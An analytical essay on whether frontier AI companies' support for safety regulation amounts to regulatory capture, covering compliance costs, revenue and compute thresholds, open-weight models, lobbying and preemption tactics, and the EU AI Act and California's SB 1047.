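*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. It also lists groups whose interests AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. If these groups gained influence over a central AI regulator, they might use it to keep AI out of their own fields, which would hurt AI companies.

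### A $20 million compliance bill

The usual argument that safety rules favour large companies is that the rules impose fixed costs, which don't grow with the size of the business. A lab with a hundred customers may need as many biologists to test its model for dangerous knowledge as a lab with a hundred million. If a hypothetical rule cost every developer $20 million a year, and each developer otherwise made 20 cents of profit on every dollar of revenue, the rule would take all the profit of a developer with $100 million in revenue but only 1% of the profit of one with $10 billion.

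| Yearly revenue | Compliance bill as a share of revenue | Compliance bill as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| $100 million | 20% | 100% |

The bill would be negligible for the largest firm but would take the smallest firm's entire profit. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) concluded from this kind of argument that regulation "would only benefit Anthropic and other highly capitalized incumbents".

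The rule in the table hurts small firms more, but the large firm doesn't necessarily come out ahead. It needs $100 million of extra sales to earn back its $20 million, so it would only break even if it drove the smallest firm out of business and took all its sales. It would profit if the rule held back many small firms at once, or one that would otherwise have become a serious competitor. OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory in 2015, so its rivals have reason to take newcomers seriously.

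Revenue may also be the wrong measure for companies that train frontier models. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an economist who said that the worry about regulation shutting out newcomers "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. A startup with $100 million in revenue might spend $1 billion of its investors' money on training. The $20 million is then 2 percent of its training bill, and investors who will pay for training can probably pay for compliance. The economist's objection is convincing for rules that cover only the most expensive models, but it gets weaker as the rules extend to cheaper ones.

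### What a size exemption changes

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting small firms. In October 2025 Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He also claimed that its warnings were exaggerated and were undermining startups, according to The Decoder. Amodei replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). According to The Decoder, he answered that SB 53, the California bill Anthropic had endorsed, would affect only companies making more than $500 million a year.

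A smaller company above the computing threshold has only a few lighter duties, and a typical startup, which buys access to somebody else's model, has none. Such startups are also Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic would gain little by hurting them.

If the $20 million rule in the example had SB 53's revenue threshold, the $100 million firm would pay nothing. The heaviest burden would fall from 20 percent of revenue to about 4 percent, for a firm just above the threshold. SB 53 itself probably costs a developer much less than $20 million, because it mainly requires developers to publish and follow documents that many already had.

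An exemption creates a new problem by penalizing firms that grow just past the threshold. In the example, a firm with $500 million in revenue makes $100 million in profit and owes nothing for compliance. If its revenue grows to $550 million, it makes $110 million, pays $20 million for compliance and keeps $90 million. It won't keep more than $100 million until its revenue passes $600 million. A company growing as fast as the leading AI developers would reach that level within months, but a slower one might put off a contract or look for a buyer. If compliance cost $2 million, the firm would recover its earlier profit at $510 million in revenue, and the problem would hardly matter.

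The exemption does not help mid-sized labs. A developer with $600 million in revenue has the same legal duties as a competitor more than thirty times its size. Legislators could phase in the duties, though each step would leave more of the market outside the common rules.

### Sacks on thresholds and custom models

On 17 October 2026, Sacks criticized a draft bill in Congress that went well beyond SB 53 and that he said Anthropic had written. He wrote that its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft set its threshold at 10^25 operations. Leading models use roughly 10^27, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*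 (2026).

His word "eventually" is important because computing gets cheaper while a fixed threshold stays the same. Suppose a training run just above the threshold costs $40 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In four years, the same run would cost $10 million. A $20 million compliance bill would go from half the cost of training to twice the cost, and many more companies could afford to train a model that the law covers. Congress could prevent this by letting a regulator raise the threshold over time.

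The EU requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. An American company that sells such a model in Europe therefore already pays for some of the work that a similar American rule would require, while a company that sells only in the United States would bear the full cost.

Sacks made the fixed-cost argument in a 30 November post, which VandeHei and Allen quote. He wrote that big labs can absorb the costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are now building. Sacks has a good point if a law imposes costs on each model. If an audit costs $2 million per model, a lab with one flagship model pays $2 million, while a much smaller company that adapts a model for each of ten clients pays $20 million.

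Whether a law would cover those adapted models depends on which computing power it counts. A small company may use very little to adapt a model that another company trained at great expense, but if the law counts the original training too, the small company would exceed the threshold. Legislators could let it rely on the original developer's tests unless it changed the model substantially. They would have to define "substantially" carefully, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

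Sacks also dislikes approval regimes in principle. In August he called Amodei's proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and a handicap against China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. A queue could hurt small firms even if the tests were free, because a startup waiting to release its first model, unlike an established lab, has no previous model to sell in the meantime.

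According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Dickinson also prefers general law that courts apply case by case. An advantage of liability is that a small company that harms nobody owes no damages, although it may still have to buy insurance. But a company worth $100 million can't pay for a $10 billion disaster, so it has less reason than a much larger company to prevent one, and it can undercut more careful competitors. Liability would therefore leave part of the problem that the companies say they want to solve.

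### Open-weight models

Some safety rules would burden developers of open-weight models the most. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. After that, they can't see how people use the model or take it back. A rule that required developers to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would be expensive for a company with a closed model, but a company that had already published its weights would be unable to comply. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would not help open-weight developers whose revenue exceeds it.

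In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using its warning about a cyberattack that used AI to manipulate legislators into limiting open-source models. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote to a senator (Fortune, 2025). Meta also had a commercial interest in the argument, because it had built much of its AI strategy on open-weight models.

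The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a pharmaceutical company that designs the approval process for generic drugs and makes it so costly that no generics reach the market. It identifies restrictions on open-source models as the first pillar of Amodei's plan. The comparison is partly apt, because a free model nearly as good as Anthropic's limits what Anthropic can charge, just as a generic limits the price of a branded drug. But it fails on safety, because a generic contains the same active ingredient as a drug that regulators have already found safe, while an open-weight model may be new and its users can remove its safeguards.

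The leading companies disagree about open models. In July 2026 the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed a letter by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in support of open-weight models, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. If incumbents were working together to suppress open competitors, most of them probably wouldn't have signed. Anthropic's absence is equally consistent with a wish to protect its closed models and a belief that nobody should publish something dangerous that they can't take back.

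### Cohere's charge of a cartel

The Canadian AI developer Cohere published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay on pacing. In it, Aidan Gomez, who runs the company, accepted that "AI needs guardrails" but objected to a handful of dominant companies writing them, setting the speed of progress for everyone and asking to bend competition law as they did so. He called this "a cartel by any other name".

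Gomez supported the charge with two historical examples. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings, so it designated three rating firms without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. These firms were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they later gave top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. In his other example, carmakers won an exemption from European competition law in 1985 after arguing that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex and safety-critical.

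The ratings example is a good warning about how to choose evaluators, but it doesn't quite support Gomez's argument. The barrier protected existing rating firms from new ones, but AI developers are in the position of the bond issuers, which it didn't protect from other issuers. The carmakers are a closer match because they used a safety argument to get control over other businesses.

A cartel also differs from a fixed cost because its members gain by competing less with each other, which leaves their customers with higher prices or worse products. If the leading labs agreed to slow down and Cohere stayed outside the agreement, Cohere could catch up. The agreement would hurt Cohere only if it bound Cohere too, or if the members used their influence to write standards that Cohere couldn't meet.

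Gomez's remark about competition law was well founded. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the Trump administration thought the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. A broad exemption would be hard to justify on safety grounds alone, since companies could also use it to discuss prices and product launches. A narrow one could cover a specific safety measure, with government officials present at the discussions.

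Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could sustain a cartel like the one that oil-exporting countries use to limit production. Zuckerberg doesn't want to join one, and tech executives seem too fond of cutthroat competition. These points make a lasting private cartel improbable, but they are less reassuring about a compulsory limit set by Congress, because Zuckerberg couldn't opt out of a statute.

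### Karpf and the company in the lead

Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the race. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He also thinks Anthropic's proposals all benefit the company, and that it will revise them if they get in its way.

How much a slowdown would favour the leader depends on its design. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its nearest competitor. If both have to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, the wait doesn't help the competitor catch up. If the law instead caps capability at the leader's current level, the competitor catches up in six months. Karpf's suspicion therefore applies more to the waiting period Amodei proposed in November than to the shared capability limits Altman and Brockman proposed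 on the same day.

Even a waiting period could hurt the leader. If better models speed up research, a leader that expects to pull further ahead loses that chance when everyone slows down. A purely selfish leader would want the rule mainly if it feared a rival was about to overtake it.

Karpf's other main objection is that outside evaluators at Anthropic would not stay independent. If Anthropic's backers paid them as much as its own engineers, he says, they would depend on the company's success, and if they earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside those engineers, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron, an energy company, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop its fraud. He argues that banking supervisors do better because the government requires their presence and can impose large fines. Amodei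 has asked governments to require evaluators too, so the objection is strongest against the voluntary version that Anthropic adopted first.

Karpf and Sacks both think Anthropic wants rules that suit itself, but they want opposite remedies. Sacks wants fewer rules because he fears they will be too heavy for small firms. Karpf fears they will be too light on Anthropic and wants more aggressive enforcement, including by the Federal Trade Commission.

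### What policy experts said in 2024

Wei and colleagues defined capture as occurring when industry influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest, whether the policy is too strict or too weak, so their definition covers both complaints. They interviewed policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024, before the fight over SB 1047 and when the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worked in American research institutes, universities and advocacy groups. The interviewees also included a current and a former congressional staffer, and four of the sessions were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

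Each expert saw a list of ways companies can influence policy and picked the ones they thought mattered most in AI. The table gives the most common answers.

| Channel | Sessions (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials in private, at dinners and at briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or give them access to computing power |
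| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or publicise only favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to admired executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor coverage and cultivate journalists |

Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Experts in only three sessions discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that barriers to entry were a current problem. One was the economist who mentioned billion-dollar training runs. The other thought that AI developers had not yet made enough money from their products to worry about protecting them. That reason is now out of date because, as Karpf notes, Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters.

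A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Another expert worried that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, essentially set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later required large developers to have such policies. This looks like successful agenda-setting, but under Wei and colleagues' definition it is capture only if a different law would have been better for the public.

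The interviews show what a small group of informed outsiders believed in early 2024. The researchers didn't choose the experts at random, and giving them a list of channels may have prompted some of their answers. Experts in 15 sessions thought agenda-setting was important, but that doesn't establish that it changed any particular law. Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that they had. They also questioned the sincerity of some companies and investors that accuse others of capture, since the accusation often serves the accuser's interests.

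The more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws instead on news articles published around major international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, and AI companies' methods resembled those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can document methods that interviewees might only suspect, but they leave out whatever journalists didn't discover. A resemblance to the tobacco industry's methods also doesn't establish that AI companies want to burden their rivals.

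### Which capture claims survive

Large AI companies as a group do not appear to want strict rules in order to shut out small firms. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which was much stricter than SB 53, and Zuckerberg still opposes any review before release. They would have had good reason to support an expensive rule if they had expected it to hurt their competitors more than themselves.

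Amodei has complained that critics apply the idea of regulatory capture to AI in "nonsensical ways". In August 2026 he rejected what he called a Silicon Valley shorthand in which regulation means capture and capture means concentrated power, and wrote that many people elsewhere see regulation as a constraint on companies. This is a fair answer to Reason's claim that regulation would benefit only incumbents, because a rule that prevented a biological attack would benefit everyone. It is also fair to call the charge of capture misplaced against SB 53, given the bill's exemptions. But his reply doesn't answer the narrower objections about where Congress sets a threshold or whether it charges companies for each model.

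An approval regime with expensive tests and a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would probably burden mid-sized labs and new entrants more than Anthropic or OpenAI, whatever its sponsors intended. Strict duties to monitor or recall models would hold back open-weight developers even more. Legislators might still decide that the added safety was worth the loss of competition.

The former staffer's theory, that companies want the law to require what they already do, has the best support. Anthropic acknowledged that SB 53 would formalise existing practices at several frontier developers. The theory also explains how a company could oppose SB 1047 and accept SB 53 out of self-interest. However, a law that costs the leaders little because they already comply is unlikely to ruin competitors that also comply. It mostly burdens laggards, as supporters of a level playing field would want.

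A company's support for a low threshold is weak evidence of its motive, because a company that fears being undercut by small, careless competitors and one that hopes to burden them would both want the law to cover them. The two should disagree about who pays for testing. If the government tested small developers' models quickly and at public expense, a company worried about undercutting would still get the common rules it asked for, but one hoping to raise its rivals' costs would lose most of its advantage.

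## The case that companies back rules in general and resist them in particular

Many safety advocates and civil society groups doubt that the companies want strict rules at all, even to burden their rivals. They think a company earns goodwill by asking for regulation and gives up nothing until a legislature writes a bill.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation", but that fifteen months after Altman told Congress regulation was essential, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, JB Branch of the consumer group Public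 Citizen replied that the same companies were paying lobbyists to weaken or block safeguards.

A company that cared only about money might ask Congress for a rule but refuse to endorse a state bill containing the same rule. Suppose the rule would cost the company $100 million a year, and supporting it in public earns $5 million in goodwill. In a deadlocked Congress, the company's request might raise the rule's chances from 2 to 3 percent, at an expected cost of $1 million, so the company comes out $4 million ahead. If the state bill is close to a final vote, the company's endorsement might raise the bill's chances from 50 to 70 percent, at an expected cost of $20 million, so the company would lose $15 million. A company that wanted the rule would work hardest on the state bill, where its support would make the most difference.

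### Asking the legislature least likely to act

A company can ask Congress for a national AI law and take on no new duties if Congress doesn't pass one. When a state takes up its own bill, the company can oppose it on the grounds that AI should be regulated at the federal level, while still calling for regulation.

Congress has given companies good reason to expect inaction. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards. Little followed. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for more oversight in September 2026, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive.

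OpenAI's 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* fits the pattern. It urged California to avoid duplicating safety frameworks that the federal government and its allies were already developing. As its American example of such a framework, the company cited its own commitment, which no statute required, to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models.

But a sincere company would also go to Congress, since only Congress can set one rule for the whole country. And Congress might have acted. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said in September 2026 that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). A request to Congress is therefore weak evidence of evasion. The company's response to a state bill with the same duties while Congress is deadlocked is more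 revealing.

### Supporting a mild law early

After an alarming incident, voters want legislators to do something. If a company helps legislators pass a mild law, they can say they have acted. The sponsor of a stricter bill the next year hears that the state already has an AI safety law and should wait to see how it works. If other states have copied the mild law, the sponsor also has to explain why this state should be different.

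Lehane has openly described a strategy close to this one. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, he called it "reverse federalism," in which OpenAI helps large states pass matching laws that together amount to a national standard. He believed California and New York would regulate anyway and that the only question was how. His model was data privacy, where tech lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress never passed a federal one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode AI told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken California's law and then pressed Governor Hochul to bring New York's into line with it.

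Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* goes further, arguing that weak regulation is as bad as none. That claim seems too strong for disclosure laws, which give outsiders facts they can use to argue for stricter ones. The Illinois bill also suggests that a mild law can be a first step toward a stricter one. Legislators there added yearly audits to the duties that California and New York had adopted, and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Calvin had expected the company to push to leave the audits out, and said he was pleasantly surprised.

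In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) named safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements of a state law, and warned of "policy creep" if states did not stick to them. Lehane seemed to be ruling out further requirements, but by September OpenAI was endorsing more California bills, including AB 1864 on biological threats, the news site Forkast reported.

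### Trading a federal rule for the removal of state rules

A company can also offer to support a federal law on condition that it overrides state laws. Suppose the states where a company operates require a safety framework, incident reports and audits, and a federal bill requires only the framework and bars states from requiring more. A company that backs the bill can truthfully say it supported binding national regulation, even though the bill would reduce its duties. If the bill overrode state laws immediately but its own requirement took effect a year later, the company would have none of these duties during that year.

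According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI proposed in March 2025 that the federal government override state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary framework instead, with no federal rules and a single "front door" to federal agencies.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would block state laws about AI development for three years, and it met the same suspicion. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *130 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) quotes a letter in which the groups disputed the main argument for preemption, that companies face a patchwork of conflicting state laws. They replied that states had passed very few regulatory bills and had deliberately harmonized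 them.

OpenAI's own state campaign supports the groups' point. The more closely state laws match, the less a company needs Congress to override them, unless it wants protection from stricter laws that states might pass later.

### Letting someone else object

A company's chief executive praises regulation in a speech. Then a trade association that the company belongs to testifies against a specific bill, or the bill's sponsor faces a campaign by a super PAC funded by one of the company's executives. Other legislators notice what happened to the sponsor. The company itself has not opposed the bill, so its public statements remain consistent.

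Politico reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded in part by Greg Brockman, had spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. Before the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

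OpenAI was courting state legislatures while its president helped fund a campaign to override them. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argued that these positions are consistent if the company's constant aim is to influence who writes the rules.

There are innocent explanations too. An executive may donate without consulting the company, and a trade association's members may disagree with one another. But a company that dislikes what its association is doing can say so publicly or stop paying its dues. If it does neither for several years, legislators can reasonably treat the association's position as acceptable to the company.

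### Safety research as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety work to hold off regulation. They build on a 2003 paper by the legal scholar Tim Wu, which describes two ways to reduce the burden of a law. People can avoid the law, as the programmers of file-sharing networks did when they designed software to get around copyright, or they can change it, mainly by lobbying.

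Yew and Judge think AI companies use technology both to avoid existing laws and to influence new ones. A company that encrypts personal data before sharing it, for example, can argue that privacy law no longer applies to the data. Safety evaluations, techniques for aligning models with human values, and open releases of models can affect which laws governments write. Google told the EU in 2021 that open-source software was critical to innovation and should be outside the AI Act, and the final act exempted much of it.

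Yew and Judge use the term "regulatory backburning" for a loop in how companies treat evaluations. The term comes from the practice of fighting a wildfire with a controlled one. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will add these protections". They also tell governments that the science of testing is too "nascent" for strict laws. The natural response is to fund more research, and the companies contribute. Better research then makes the voluntary promises look more trustworthy, which weakens the demand for a law.

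Much of the evidence for this case comes from the companies' own documents. In a 2023 response to a request for comment, OpenAI called risk evaluation nascent. Writing about SB 1047, Amodei said the science was new and that this was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". When Anthropic introduced its safety framework in 2023, it assured customers that the framework would not alter current uses of its model Claude.

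A company can consistently call a test good enough to trust but too immature to require, convenient as that sounds, because it can replace a bad test within weeks, while a legislature may take years. Yew and Judge identify a use that companies can make of the safety techniques. They don't argue that the techniques are ineffective, and their quotations don't establish that any government dropped a rule as a result. The argument that the science is immature should also stop applying as the science improves. Amodei did ask for compulsory testing in June 2026, saying that the risks had become clearer. A company would be harder to believe if it kept making the argument indefinitely while relying on the same tests to reassure the public.

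A related worry is that companies swamp regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. Their data don't cover what companies tell officials in private.

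### The coalition letter of September 2026

In mid-September 2026, members of the Senate Commerce Committee were negotiating a bipartisan AI bill. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. They ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks. They described three demands as the minimum for a federal law:

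- The government, and not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluation of advanced models should be compulsory.
- Congress should set a floor and let states add to it.

The groups acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency but complained that it went "only as far as tech companies will allow". Their first demand would go beyond SB 53, which sets no particular standard. Their third would rule out trading strong state laws for a weaker federal one.

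OpenAI's language was already close to that of the groups. In July, Lehane wrote that democratic governments should make the critical decisions, "not solely" the frontier labs. That wording still leaves the companies a role, and the disagreement is about how large it is. The groups' letter didn't propose particular standards or endorse a bill, so it left the hardest drafting to others, as a company's appeal does.

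### The companies' reply

A company that wants a rule doesn't have to support every bill that contains it. Suppose a bill requires audits and also makes a developer liable for anything a stranger does with an altered copy of its model. A company could want the audits and still conclude that the liability clause would ruin careful and careless developers alike. People with no models to sell can also have doubts about a bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom with concerns about SB 1047, although the AI Now Institute thinks they were falling in line with the industry.

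A company may also sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state laws. More than 781 AI bills were pending in state legislatures in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). That number exaggerates the burden on frontier developers, since many bills never pass and many concern other issues, such as discrimination by automated systems. But even a few laws can conflict. If one state requires an incident report within a day and another requires a fuller one within three, a company has to satisfy both during an emergency. Lehane adds that federal experts have access to classified systems that states lack. That is a good reason for the federal government to test models for national security risks, but a weaker reason to stop a state from requiring more disclosure.

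Finally, a company may accept a weak bill because a strong one would fail. "No discussion draft with a realistic path to passage will be perfect," Lehane wrote of the proposals in Congress. Suppose a strict bill would prevent 10 serious accidents but has a 10 percent chance of passing, while a mild bill would prevent 3 and has an 80 percent chance. On average, the strict bill would prevent 1 accident and the mild bill 2.4, so a safety advocate who could back only one should choose the mild bill.

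That calculation changes if the company is part of the reason the strict bill is likely to fail. If its support would raise the strict bill's chances to 40 percent, the bill would prevent 4 accidents on average and be the better choice. A company that is organizing opposition to a bill can't fairly cite the bill's poor chances as a reason not to support it.

### Telling honest disagreement from evasion

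Suppose Alder, the invented developer that called for compulsory audits, objects to a state audit bill because one clause would give auditors a copy of its model, which thieves might then steal from them. Legislators can check this specific objection and amend the clause. If Alder said only that the bill would "stifle innovation", they would not know what to amend.

Alder then proposes alternative text that would have auditors work on its premises, and the legislators accept it. If Alder supports the bill, its disagreement was probably honest. If it raises a new objection that it could have raised at the start, and then another once the legislators resolve that one, it is probably trying to stop the bill. A company should move toward support when legislators partly meet its objections, as Anthropic did when it went from opposing SB 1047 to hedged support, though the AI Now Institute accused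 it of waffling.

A company can also gut a bill by proposing alternative text. If Alder's amendment let it choose which models the auditors saw, the bill would still require audits, but Alder could keep any model out of them. Legislators can ask whether the amended bill would still restrain the careless competitor that Alder says it fears.

Outsiders can apply these tests only when they can see what a company asked for. Lehane told Politico that governors' offices often make the decision, and a company can raise its objections there without publishing them. A company that wants people to believe it is acting in good faith can release its letters and proposed amendments.

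A company's conduct outside the legislature is harder to interpret. A company that sincerely wants regulation may still drop an expensive precaution because its rivals are undercutting it, but it should then ask for a law that requires every company to take that precaution. A company that supports rules only in general has no reason to want the precaution restored.

| Reading | Bills | Spending | Conduct without a rule |
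|---|---|---|---|
| The company sincerely wants common rules | Supports strict bills that could pass, and drops its objections once legislators meet them | Funds supporters of binding rules and disowns allies who oppose them | Accepts some costly precautions, and if rivals force it to drop one, asks for a law requiring it |
| The company wants to burden its rivals | Supports duties that weigh more on rivals, and resists exemptions or public funding that would spare them | Lobbies over thresholds, exemptions and who pays | Already does what it wants the law to require of others |
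| The company supports rules only in general | Praises distant or mild bills, and finds new objections to strict ones that could pass | Funds opponents of strict bills, often through associations or super PACs | Keeps cheap promises and drops expensive ones without asking for a law to restore them |

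## The EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it reserved the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators then had to decide how to treat general-purpose systems, which have both high-risk and low-risk uses. OpenAI tried to influence that decision, and TIME magazine later obtained records of its efforts from the Commission through freedom of information requests.

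### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. The employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk and subject them to requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

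That September, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page white paper. It argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The company wanted several changes:

- The Act should not class all general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.
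- Developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for officials to reassess it.
- Some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, should not count as high-risk.

OpenAI got most of what it asked for. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. It also dropped the amendment about human-looking content and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Perrigo calls this the final text, but the Parliament still had to negotiate with national governments. The final Act kept the separate treatment of general-purpose models.

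Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." It is unclear whether OpenAI caused the changes, because Google and Microsoft, both much larger, had lobbied for the same approach. They wanted the strictest duties for companies that apply AI to high-risk uses rather than those that build general-purpose systems.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since a recruiter knows that it is ranking job applicants, while the developer of the model may not. But the recruiter can't retrain the model or examine how it was built. If a law bound only the recruiter, developers could skip safety work that nobody else can do, and a careful developer could still lose business to one that skipped it.

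Perrigo's article appeared five weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency to license powerful models. A revocable licence would probably have been a heavier burden than high-risk status in Europe. OpenAI could reconcile the two positions by saying that GPT-3 was too weak to need a licence. The white paper was also eight months older than the testimony, so the company may have changed its mind. But OpenAI had objected to the Act covering all its general-purpose systems by default, not just GPT-3, and Perrigo does not report that it ever asked Europe for licences. It did support the new category of foundation models, and so accepted some binding duties. Still, it sought lighter regulation in Brussels, where a law was on its way, than in Washington, where Congress had no licensing bill close to passing.

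Within ten days of his testimony, Altman also told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it was unable to comply, then said that the company had no plans to leave. The threat wasn't necessarily a bluff, since a company may have to leave a market whose rules it can't follow. But it was still strange to say this while touring world capitals to call for global regulation.

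In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI could sign to help show that they were complying with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed all of it. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act's duties apply to Meta anyway, so signing put the other companies at less of a competitive disadvantage than it would have without a law.

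### SB 1047 before and after the August amendments

California's SB 1047 was closer to what Altman and Amodei had requested in 2023, because it dealt directly with catastrophic risks from the largest models. The version the California Legislature passed, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

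Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write and publish a safety framework. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The tests and audits would have been compulsory, but this was not a licensing system, because no official would have had to approve a release.

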